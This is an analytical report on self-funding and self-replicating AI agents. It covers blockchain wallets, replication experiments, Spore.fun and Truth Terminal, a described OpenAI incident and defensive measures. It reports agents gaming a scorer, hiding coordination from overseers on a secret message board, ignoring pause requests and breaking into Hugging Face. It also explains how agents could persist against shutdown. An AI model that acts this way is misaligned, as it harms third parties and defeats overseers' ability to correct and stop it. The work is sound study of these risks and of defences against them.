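In April 2026, Qu and colleagues set out what a self-sovereign agent would need. Such an agent would pay for the computers it runs on and start new copies of itself as old ones disappeared. This would make it harder to stop by finding those computers and asking their owners to shut it down. In this account, blockchains are mainly a place to keep money.

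### Four properties and four levels

In their definition, an agent can work unsupervised (operational independence), pay its own expenses (resource autonomy), move or copy itself between systems (persistence) and adjust to change (adaptive capability).

An agent can have some of these properties without the others, so Qu and colleagues arrange them in levels. A level 1 agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supervises it and supplies its accounts and computers. At level 2 it covers its own costs but still runs on one host. A level 3 agent can start new copies and give them its keys, policies and memory, so it survives as long as one copy does. At level 4 it can also rewrite its own code, test the changes and undo those that fail.

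Qu and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the agent's main goal, such as survival or a steady income, and that the agent never changes it. A self-sovereign agent therefore need not have escaped from anyone. Dean Ball writes on his site, Hyperdimensional, that he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

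### Earning enough to pay the bills

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week, must at least equal its operating cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the expected revenue, and $C$ is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying ledger fees, and repeating failed work. An agent that finishes one job in ten must cover the cost of all ten attempts from a single payment.

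Qu and colleagues mention an agent that, according to its builder, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker says it can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. Running it nonstop for a week would cost about $168, so an agent earning $200 would have about $32 left for everything else. The $32 is only a rough indication of how narrow the margin could be, because the figures come from unrelated systems and an agent might not need to run all the time.

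Qu and colleagues also cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. In 2025, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard, though agents have improved quickly since then. Even with better models, a high score won't show that the work was profitable, because few benchmarks record what an agent spent to finish a task.

Ball considers running costs the only intrinsic limit on copying AI. Most software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, but every copy of a large language model needs processors and electricity. He thinks any other limits must come from laws and institutions. Agents could take small jobs on freelance websites, but he expects competition among them to lower the pay until it barely covers their costs, and some to turn to crime because it pays better. Cheaper computing would not necessarily help them earn a surplus,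 since their competitors' costs would fall too.

Ball's argument applies less well to an agent that breaks into other people's computers, because the owners unknowingly pay for the electricity. But the agent still needs just as much computing, and has to find machines powerful enough to provide it.

Qu and colleagues accept the objection that agents can't earn enough for now, but reply that this may only delay self-funding agents. They argue that an agent could survive on one narrow task, or work only when conditions are good. The first suggestion is convincing, because many human businesses survive on a single product. The second is incomplete, because in a bad month the agent must either spend its savings or shut down, and if it shuts down, something else has to restart it. A wallet on a ledger would keep the savings safe in the meantime, but it couldn't restart the program.

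### When copies disappear faster than they start

The condition for level 3 is that new working copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. Suppose that 100 copies of an agent are running. Each starts new copies at a rate of 0.1 a day, or one every ten days, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.3 a day. A copy then lasts a little over three days on average and starts about a third of a replacement in that time. After ten days, the expected number still running is

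$$100 \times e^{(0.1 - 0.3) \times 10} = 100 \times e^{-2} \approx 14$$

On the same assumptions, there is an even chance that the last copy is gone by about day 23. If defenders managed a removal rate of only 0.05 a day, the 100 copies would instead grow to about 165 in the first ten days.

Now suppose the agent had also stored its notes on a ledger. The expected number of copies after ten days is still 14, because the notes don't start copies or protect them from removal. The notes would remain after the last copy disappeared, though, and someone who later launched another agent with the right keys could have it resume the old work. Defenders who removed every copy would have stopped the agent, but they might still want to find the person who could restart it.

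The calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, that every copy is equally easy to find and that new copies work as well as old ones. In practice, defenders would probably find the most careless copies first, so the last 14 might survive much longer than the first 86. The copies might also start replacements more slowly as they ran out of money, or more quickly if they noticed other copies disappearing.

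It also assumes, most importantly, that defenders remove copies one at a time. If all 100 copies sent their requests to the same company's model, the company could stop them together by closing the account. A cloud provider could do the same to every copy on its machines. Copies could start faster than they were removed, doubling in number every week, and still all vanish in an afternoon. Sality's network lasted eighteen years before CrowdStrike cut off all its machines in a single operation.

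### What a ledger can hold

Weights are the hardest component to put on a ledger because of their size. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Even after heavy compression, the file was 768 megabytes, 32,000 times the maximum size of an Ethereum contract. This model is tiny compared with some of the most capable ones, which may have more than five trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At the same compression, a model that size would take up several terabytes.

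Allen and colleagues judge current blockchains poorly suited to the storage and computing that AI development requires. They found that projects that record AI model training on a ledger seem to keep much of the data elsewhere. A ledger can still usefully store a short fingerprint of a model's weights, which lets people check that a downloaded copy is genuine. If an agent built on an open model loses its copy of the weights, that may not matter much, since anyone can download them again from an ordinary website.

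A ledger can't supply much computing power itself, but it can help an agent pay for some. In several projects, people rent out their own processors for cryptocurrency, though they can still unplug them. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, such as running an existing model, to be cheaper through these projects than at a large cloud company, but they found no systematic comparison of costs.

Ledgers handle money best. Allen and colleagues reject the claim, often made by enthusiasts, that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish an agent's ability to act on its own judgement from its ability to resist being shut down, and point out that a wallet provides neither. A wallet lets a program make payments without asking a person each time, but ordinary bank software can do this too. The ledger's advantage is that its payments are harder to block.

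That advantage depends on which cryptocurrency the agent holds. Stablecoins hold a steady value, which suits an agent with regular hosting bills, but Allen and colleagues note that the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its price can fall sharply before a bill is due. The agent also needs suppliers who accept cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues say that some companies selling access to models or cloud computing already do.

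Qu and colleagues also consider how copies of an agent might divide their income. Each copy could have its own wallet, all of them could share one with the developer, or each could keep a wallet and send part of its profit to the developer. With a shared wallet, the developer could cut off funding to every copy at once by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues nevertheless expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want the income. If they are right, many early agents will be paying a developer whose income investigators can trace.

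Credentials are small enough for a ledger but badly suited to one, since anyone could use a password written there in plain text. If the agent encrypts the password, it must keep the decryption key somewhere else, and the issuer can still cancel the password.

Notes and plans fit a ledger best, since they can be short and stay useful without anyone's permission, but they are only as reliable as the machine that reads them. Allen and colleagues explain that the owner of a machine can interrupt an agent and restore an earlier version of its memory, erasing whatever it has learned since, even if the agent runs in a TEE, the sealed part of a processor. Researchers have built systems that use other computers or a ledger to detect this, but the connection to the ledger is often flawed. Other researchers altered the stored memory of agents that managed cryptocurrency and got them to make unauthorised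 payments. A ledger can show that nobody has changed a note since the agent wrote it, but the agent may have been misled at the time.

### Why a model is harder to copy than malware

Every device in the Mozi botnet kept a complete copy of the malware and passed it to new victims. This was possible because the program was small and ran on almost any cheap router or camera. INVISIBLEFERRET, the North Korean backdoor, was small enough to store in Ethereum transactions. Programmers had decided in advance what both programs would do, so the programs only had to follow instructions.

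A language model has to run on whatever machine it occupies, and capable models need expensive hardware. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a security expert named Watkins says that copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. He doesn't think a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could feasibly copy itself at present. His objection is strong for the largest models and for companies that monitor their networks, but weaker for small models on home devices, which usually nobody monitors.

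Small models have a different problem, which is that they can fail at simple tasks. Saxton ran one on a cheap computer with four gigabytes of memory that already controlled part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it was allowed to operate. The model followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. A model that makes this kind of mistake with three devices would struggle to manage servers and money for long. However, this was one hobbyist's test of one of the smallest models available, and somewhat larger models do much better.

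### Replication tests up to 2025

Researchers began testing whether models could copy themselves well before anyone tried it on cheap devices. Allen and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which Pan and colleagues got existing models to create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Copying within one computer avoids most of the difficulty, because the machine can already run the model, and the model doesn't have to provide identification or pay for another machine.

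In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, which divides the problem into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, copying the agent onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. RepliBench contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. One group tests whether an agent can copy itself to another machine in a network, and whether that copy can do the same.

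AISI tested seven leading models. They were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating a cloud company's website, but had trouble installing copies and keeping access to the machines. The best model scored over 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success on each one would score about 50%. An agent trying to survive on the real internet would need several such steps to work in a row, and a failed attempt might alert somebody. Black and colleagues concluded that the models didn't yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

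### Replication tests in 2026

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published tests in which agents broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves. The copies then attacked more machines. Euronews (2026) reports that Palisade tested several generations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, along with Alibaba's Qwen, on computers in which the researchers had planted security flaws. Live Science reports that over twelve months of model releases, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

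The researchers had told the models to replicate, so the results measure ability and don't show that a model would try it unprompted. The Claude and GPT agents also can't have copied the models that were directing them, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those models' weights private and Palisade is an outside group. The agents could install software and some other model on a new machine, which may be enough to continue an attack, but the copy would be only as capable as the model it ran on.

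Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself) built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The worm runs an openly available model on the processors of the machines it breaks into, and uses it to work out how to attack others. No AI company can therefore refuse its requests or close its account, and it pays nothing for computing. In a test network, it found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those, and copied itself in about 88% of the successful break-ins, using ready-made tools to help. Roughly 37% of full attempts therefore succeeded.

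The worm needs victims with good processors. Zhou and Freeman (2026), working at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether models could manage with much weaker hardware. They found that a nine-billion-parameter model could set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so the boxes would need about 17 minutes to write 300 words.

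Their main test of spreading used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open model to complete every step. Smaller open models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the limits and criticisms of this work. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat their success rate as the most that could be expected outside the laboratory. The devices were also too small for GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a server of its own. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the tests showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Nolan adds his complaint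 that the researchers' own software launched the programs and told them to spread.

Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not produce a self-replicating agent, and Zhou and Freeman agree that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". GLM-5.2 could complete the copying but couldn't run on the devices, and the models that could run on cheap hardware failed to complete it. Whether one model will soon do both depends on how fast models improve. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, though they call this estimate rough. Kurtzer's objections to the test conditions don't affect that forecast, but even if it is accurate, an agent would still need a way into devices that do require a password.

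Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove more than a fifth of all copies each day to make the number fall. Cleaning up home computers has never gone that fast. In the six weeks after police and companies disabled the GameOver Zeus botnet, infections fell by 31%, which is less than 1% a day. The botnet's operators had at least lost control of the infected machines, but cutting off a command channel might not stop a replicator if each device held part of a working model. However, a TV box running a language model may work badly enough for its owner to unplug it.

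Nolan reports that when small models in these experiments left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Stored notes may therefore help new copies start, as well as preserve old work. The improvement would not always be enough to stop the number of copies from falling. If it carried over in full to the earlier example, each copy would start about 0.19 new ones a day instead of 0.1. That is still below the removal rate of 0.3, and about 32 copies would remain after ten days instead of 14.

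### Whether copying to outside computers is still out of reach

Allen and colleagues use "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might deploy such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. In the August 2026 version of their survey, they write that copying to outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". They base this on RepliBench, in which the tested models struggled particularly with identity checks.

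That judgement was already too broad when the survey appeared, because Palisade's agents and the prototype worm had both copied themselves to other machines. They avoided identity checks by breaking in instead of renting. The judgement is still reasonable for computers that nobody has prepared for a test. None of the 2026 experiments shows an agent spreading across ordinary, maintained systems and staying there while people try to remove it. They also don't show whether current models could rent computers from companies that verify their customers, as a lawful self-funding agent would have to.

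Qu and colleagues expect some agents to get past such controls. They argue that cloud companies, platforms and governments will not prevent all self-sovereign agents, because an agent can spread its copies across several companies and countries and pay from its own wallet instead of relying on a sponsor. They write that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", and that even a few agents could do a lot of harm, as early malware and botnets did.

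Control will probably be incomplete, but the number of agents that escape it matters a great deal to the people who have to deal with them. Ten copies at careless hosting companies are a much smaller problem than ten million on home devices. Control is also strongest over the most capable models because, as Nolan explains, models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. The small open models that escape this control are, for now, the least able to earn enough to cover their running costs or to copy themselves without help. If they improve as quickly as Zhou and Freeman expect, companies that control data centres will be able to stop a smaller share of the agents that can copy themselves.

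## AI agents seen holding wallets or leaving notes for one another

Palisade's agents and the prototype worm copied themselves between computers that researchers had set up for the experiments. Other agents have handled real money or worked together on live systems. Since 2024, people have given agents cryptocurrency and social media accounts, and a few developers have tried to lock themselves out of their own agents' wallets. In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at another company.

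### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes, manifestos and artwork on X (formerly Twitter). Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, created it in 2024. Its wealth came from a gift and publicity rather than paid work. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin after talking with it online. The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin* describes the money as a one-time grant. In October, somebody else launched GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on public attention) inspired by the bot's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed it and the price soared. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, the bot's holdings rose to more than $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT tokens.

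*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its own X account and wallet. However, IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey as saying that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, and Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reports that he approved the bot's posts. Ayrey is the better authority, since he would know who had the keys. According to the BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025), he asks the bot what it wants and then works to make it happen. Ayrey decided which of the bot's requests to grant.

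By October 2025, Ayrey was building a non-profit foundation that would protect the bot's autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights. Hu and colleagues say he had also considered a charitable trust, with trustees who would hold the bot's assets and guide its development. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, in a private deal that required the buyer to hold the tokens responsibly.

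Truth Terminal is poor evidence that a ledger can protect an agent from shutdown, because the person best placed to shut it down has been trying to keep it running. It is better evidence that an agent can attract supporters. An uncontrolled agent with a large following might get money, or even a computer to run on, by asking its followers.

Other developers tried to give up the control that Ayrey kept. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent named tee_hee_he, which had an X account and an Ethereum wallet. A TEE, a sealed part of a processor, generated the passwords and keys and kept them inside, so no developer could act as the agent while it ran. The design also included a timed recovery window, so the developers apparently meant to lock themselves out only temporarily.

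### Spore.fun's agents and their developers

The most ambitious experiment of this kind is Spore.fun, which its creators called a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a marketplace for renting computers with TEEs, launched it on 25 December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) followed it for about four months. Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced its descendants' money on the Solana ledger and interviewed two of the developers.

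Each agent launched a memecoin, promoted it on X and used the proceeds to rent a computer from Phala, where a TEE held its keys. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the program created a child agent with a new wallet, a new coin and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was programmed to send its remaining money to a common fund and shut itself down.

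The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, none of the 13 descendants was still running, but the original was. The original agent's coin had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000. The wallet balance is the better guide to how long the agent could pay its rent, because selling a large share of a memecoin usually drives down the price.

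Because the ledgers were public, traders known as snipers could watch the wallets that paid for new launches and buy up each new coin the moment it appeared, which left little for anyone else. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out Generation 1, by which they apparently mean the first attempts to produce children, since the original agent survived. The developers responded by spreading each launch across seven coins and keeping the one the snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers complained, so the developers switched to a randomised launch. The agents therefore depended on their developers more than the project's slogan, "AI must be created only by AI", suggests.

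Anyone with an X account could also add to the agents' memory, even though the TEE kept the machine's owner from editing it. Each agent stored the replies it received on X inside the TEE, and these influenced what it wrote later. Some users repeated an insult until an agent began to echo it.

Adam and Eve had identical code, but after about two weeks their posts were very different. When a developer proposed letting the public contribute to their offspring's settings, Adam posted against the idea and Eve posted in favor of it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance, not to conscious intent. An agent that restored its notes from a ledger could also drift from its original purpose as it added new notes, even if nobody had altered the old ones.

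Spore.fun's agents depended on X for publicity. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer service, and could suspend bots it considered manipulative. Spore.fun's developers could also end any agent at will, using what Hu and Rong call a "kill switch".

Later papers contradict this account. Hu and Rong (2026) say in *Sovereign Agents* that even the original developers could not terminate Spore.fun's agents after launching them. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, cite Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human could "reach in and stop". The 2025 study is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers and mentions a specific way to shut the agents down. Unless the developers later gave up that ability, they could have stopped the agents but chose to let them run.

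### Why builders lock themselves out

Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten public talks to find out why people build them. The main motive was trust. People who buy a new token often worry that its creator will sell a large holding and disappear. One developer said buyers feel safer when an agent holds the keys, because then the token "won't be dumped". Another said depositors need proof that nobody can hijack the agent, which a TEE can provide. Some distrusted large companies, and one liked the idea of an agent that would keep carrying out a group's policy as its members changed.

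Hu and colleagues found many of these people by contacting known developers and asking for referrals, so the sample probably favours believers. Their answers still suggest that builders are mostly trying to reassure customers rather than to help an agent escape. Resistance to shutdown can be a side effect, because a safeguard that stops a dishonest developer from taking the money out of an agent's wallet also stops an honest one from stepping in when the agent makes a mistake.

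One interviewee, a manager at a cryptocurrency company, pointed out that the models and the program connecting them are not on a ledger, and that agents mostly deal with people on centralised platforms. Another, a developer who said his agent ran without human intervention, also described a system in which one key, several keys or a vote could govern its updates, which would still let whoever held the keys or won the vote change the agent.

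*Sovereign Agents* compares such cases by "infrastructural hardness", the degree to which the systems beneath an agent resist intervention by any single party. The six layers it considers are the physical network, the internet, the ledger, the market for computing power, the TEE and the agent itself. It rates Spore.fun near the top of the scale and Truth Terminal lower, because X could suspend Truth Terminal's account. A third agent, Freysa, guarded a pool of prize money that people tried to talk it into releasing. People could change its decision only by persuading it, but its independence extended only to the prize.

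The list of layers is useful for working out who could intervene, but Hu and Rong sometimes overestimate how much the layers protect an agent. They write that validators can't selectively block a contract without breaking the rules, but Sui's validators did something close to that in 2025 when they ignored a thief's transactions. A computer's owner can also unplug it, even if it has a TEE. Hu and Rong note that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. Of the designs they examined, Spore.fun's was one of the hardest to stop, yet 13 of its 14 agents were gone in under five months without anyone breaking into a TEE or altering the ledger.

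### Newer deployments

By 2026, ledgers listed far more agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard that lets agents register a public identity and collect reviews on a ledger. Most registered identities never became active agents. On Ethereum, 53% of them lacked the link that should lead to a description of the agent, compared with 37% on the Base ledger and 9% on BNB Smart Chain. The number of registrations is therefore a bad measure of how many agents are active, and an even worse measure of how many support themselves.

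In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey published in May 2026, one of the emptiest categories is agents that fund their own operation through income on a ledger. The survey appeared about a year and a half after Spore.fun's launch. Qu and colleagues may still be right to call self-sovereign agents "a near-term possibility", but so far few of the growing number of agents with wallets cover their costs with what they earn.

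Some newer agents have handled large sums badly. *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (Noda, 2026) describes an agent that sent $441,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for $310. The people who fund an agent can limit this danger by restricting its spending. An uncontrolled agent would have nobody to set such a limit, and a single mistake could leave it unable to pay for its computer.

Hu and Long imagine an agent that would be much harder to bankrupt. In their design project, a living person writes instructions for an agent that would start work after the person's death, with money to pay for its own upkeep. One participant of Chinese background wanted the agent to bless the family's grandchildren at the Qingming festival each year, and suggested that the grandchildren send it cryptocurrency as an offering. Hu and Long have simulated these agents but never activated one. They point out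 that companies such as Venice.ai already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. An agent could therefore buy that access without identifying itself, although the company could still shut down.

Agents can also fail to cooperate on a system built for that purpose. Ye et al. (2026) studied EvoMap, a network where agents publish pieces of work for others to reuse. Their data covered 128,000 agents and 1.5 million shared items, 98% of which had never been reused. A shared place to store information evidently isn't enough to make agents work together. The agents at OpenAI had no official place to share information, but they had similar problems to solve and made much more use of what they found.

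### The message boards inside OpenAI

On 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI needed a file it couldn't get. It left a note asking whether another agent had the file, in a shared store of software packages that agents used to install programs. The store was ordinary company storage on OpenAI's research network. Other agents found the note and similar ones, and the store gradually became a message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that unauthorised communication often began when one agent saved a note as a form of memory and others found it.

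By 4 July the agents were using the store so heavily that it stopped working. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the board. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that they wiped the board without knowing it existed, which was true of the leaders handling the outage but not of everyone at the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the store to exchange messages, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

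OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day. The old messages, which a ledger would have preserved, were gone, so the agents couldn't have learned how to do this from them. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the first board was in use, and unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. The habit therefore probably survived in the model's weights. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from exercises in which they were allowed to cooperate.

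### What 1,200 agents did together

The fullest account of the second board is an outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Their counts are approximate because AI agents read much of the material for them.

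More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never joined. Many of those that did had been given a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve in the intended way. Their shared aim of tricking the automatic scorer into passing them kept the group together.

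About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread on 11 July, more than 90% quickly took part. The attack was pointless even for the agents' own aims, because they already had answers that would probably have passed. They feared a further check that OpenAI had never put in place.

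The board let agents continue one another's work. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same exercise as the founder. The founder gave it a file of findings, and the newcomer became one of the main coordinators. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the group. These agents were willing to end their own runs early, so survival was not their main goal.

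They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though it had permission. A digital signature, like those used by botnets and Nostr, could have proved which agent sent the message, but not that the sender had authority to approve an attack. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The incident doesn't show whether the board led agents to misbehave or attracted those already inclined to, since many were looking for a way to cheat before they found the board.

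Hundreds of agents that had never worked together could therefore divide up a large job within days, using nothing more specialised than a company's software store. They needed somewhere they could all read and write quickly, and the store was ideal as long as nobody was watching it. A ledger would have been slower and would have charged a fee for each message.

### Discovery and shutdown

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's systems. The next day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and linked the two investigations. This was 12 days after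 the second board appeared and more than two months after the first note. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised OpenAI's report as an account of several missed warnings.

By then the attack had mostly died down. Many runs had ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity had fallen sharply. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs stopped at once. The board was still there, but it couldn't restart the agents that had used it.

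On 19 July, however, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access. This is the clearest example in the incident of stored state outlasting the agents that created it. The later agents could do this only because OpenAI had started them for another test and given them access to the same storage.

Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it began stopping the tests. It disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked down its weights. On 29 July, ten days after OpenAI began stopping the tests, they found and shut down the last active version, which was still running on the company's own computers with little traffic.

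The weights never left OpenAI's computers, as Dean Ball pointed out when he distinguished rogue agents from sovereign ones. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and stored some files in an account at another company, but the model directing them still ran on OpenAI's hardware, so when OpenAI stopped the model, all the agents stopped. If the board had been on a ledger, its messages would have survived, but the agents would still have stopped.

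By OpenAI's count, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, along with credentials and limited internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and tightened its isolation and monitoring. On 23 July two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident as an example.

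### No known survival through a ledger or relay

None of these cases shows an uncontrolled agent using a ledger or a message relay to survive a shutdown. Spore.fun's original agent had its own money on a ledger, but its developers chose to let it run. OpenAI's agents acted without anyone's permission, but their messages were on company storage and the company was able to stop the model. In October 2026, Sourbut still classed the full escape of an AI system as hypothetical.

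There could be a case that nobody has reported. A small agent on a rented computer would attract little attention, and its owner might have good reason to keep quiet. But an old wallet that starts making payments again would not prove that an agent had survived, since a person with the key could make the same payments. Convincing evidence would have to show that someone tried to stop the agent and shut down every copy they could find, and that another copy then resumed its work using notes or money from the ledger. Investigators would also need evidence from outside the ledger to rule out that a person had restarted it.

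## What operators can detect and stop

An uncontrolled agent with notes or money on a ledger would still depend on other people's networks, payment services and computers, and each owner could notice something different. An office might see unexplained requests to a ledger, while a hosting company might see a new customer renting far more computing power than usual. AI companies can observe an agent most closely, because they can read a model's reasoning while it works, but only if it runs on computers they control. Nobody has yet had to use these measures against an agent that had escaped its makers, so the evidence for them comes from malware, simulated attacks and the 2026 incidents at AI companies.

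### Organisations and their own computers

A company that manages its employees' computers can watch for machines that contact a blockchain without a business reason. In an accounting firm where nobody works with cryptocurrency, even one request to a blockchain access provider would be worth investigating. The firm could find out which program sent the request and block the provider if nobody needed it.

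Kojusner and colleagues put more emphasis on stopping the download that follows the lookup. Administrators can prevent browsers from saving risky file types, such as installers, and the researchers call this "the most direct and effective way" to stop an attack. Administrators can also update browsers automatically and tell staff that they will never have to update Chrome by hand, so that staff recognize any such request as a scam. Kojusner and colleagues also suggest blocking known malicious websites and any access points that investigators have linked to an attack.

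This advice fits UNC5142's fake Chrome updates well but UNC5342's fake job interviews less well, because software developers download unfamiliar code for work, and a strict ban would hinder them. Kojusner and colleagues don't say how many infections these policies have prevented. The training is probably still worthwhile, since it costs very little and works against fake updates whether or not the attack uses a ledger.

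By June 2026, Unit 42 had reported 29,000 detections of Aeternum, the botnet kit that takes its commands from the Polygon ledger. These detections show that a security product can recognise the malware in ordinary use. But nobody knows how many infections the product missed, so the figure doesn't give a success rate.

Every sample that Unit 42 examined made the same request to its contract, and Unit 42 used that request as a fingerprint to find related samples. Looking for this request disrupts lawful users less than blocking access providers does, because ordinary applications use the same providers. It may also catch more than blocking does, because Unit 42 lists fewer than half as many access points for one sample as Qrator Labs counted for the malware.

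Unit 42 also took over part of an infection in its laboratory. One sample had installed a remote-control program that connected to a conventional server, and the researchers used settings from the program to connect it to their own control panel. This worked because that part of the attack didn't rely on the ledger.

Nobody has a comparable fingerprint for an uncontrolled AI agent. An organisation looking for such an agent would have to investigate any unexplained lookup, or look for signs of the model itself, such as a download of several gigabytes or a processor that stays busy all night. If the agent had broken into the organisation's computers, blocking access to the ledger would cut it off from the notes it kept on the ledger, but it could keep running until somebody found it.

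These restrictions mostly inconvenience the organisation's own staff and don't affect people outside it. Administrators would have to make exceptions for any staff who build blockchain software or handle cryptocurrency payments.

### Access providers, exchanges and token issuers

A blockchain access provider can see which smart contract a customer is reading and suspend the account, though not every provider responded when Google reported abuse. Suspending an account that reads a known malicious contract does little harm to anyone else. Examining every customer's lookups would harm lawful users more, because lookups can reveal which wallets and applications a person is interested in.

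Companies that handle money can do more. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2026) compares ledgers with banks, which can monitor payments, stop them and freeze accounts. On a ledger, the nearest equivalents are the places where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or for goods. Exchanges and companies that run custodial wallets, where the company holds its customers' keys, can check a customer's identity and refuse a suspicious payment. The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze tokens even in a wallet whose owner has the only key, because the token's contract includes that power.

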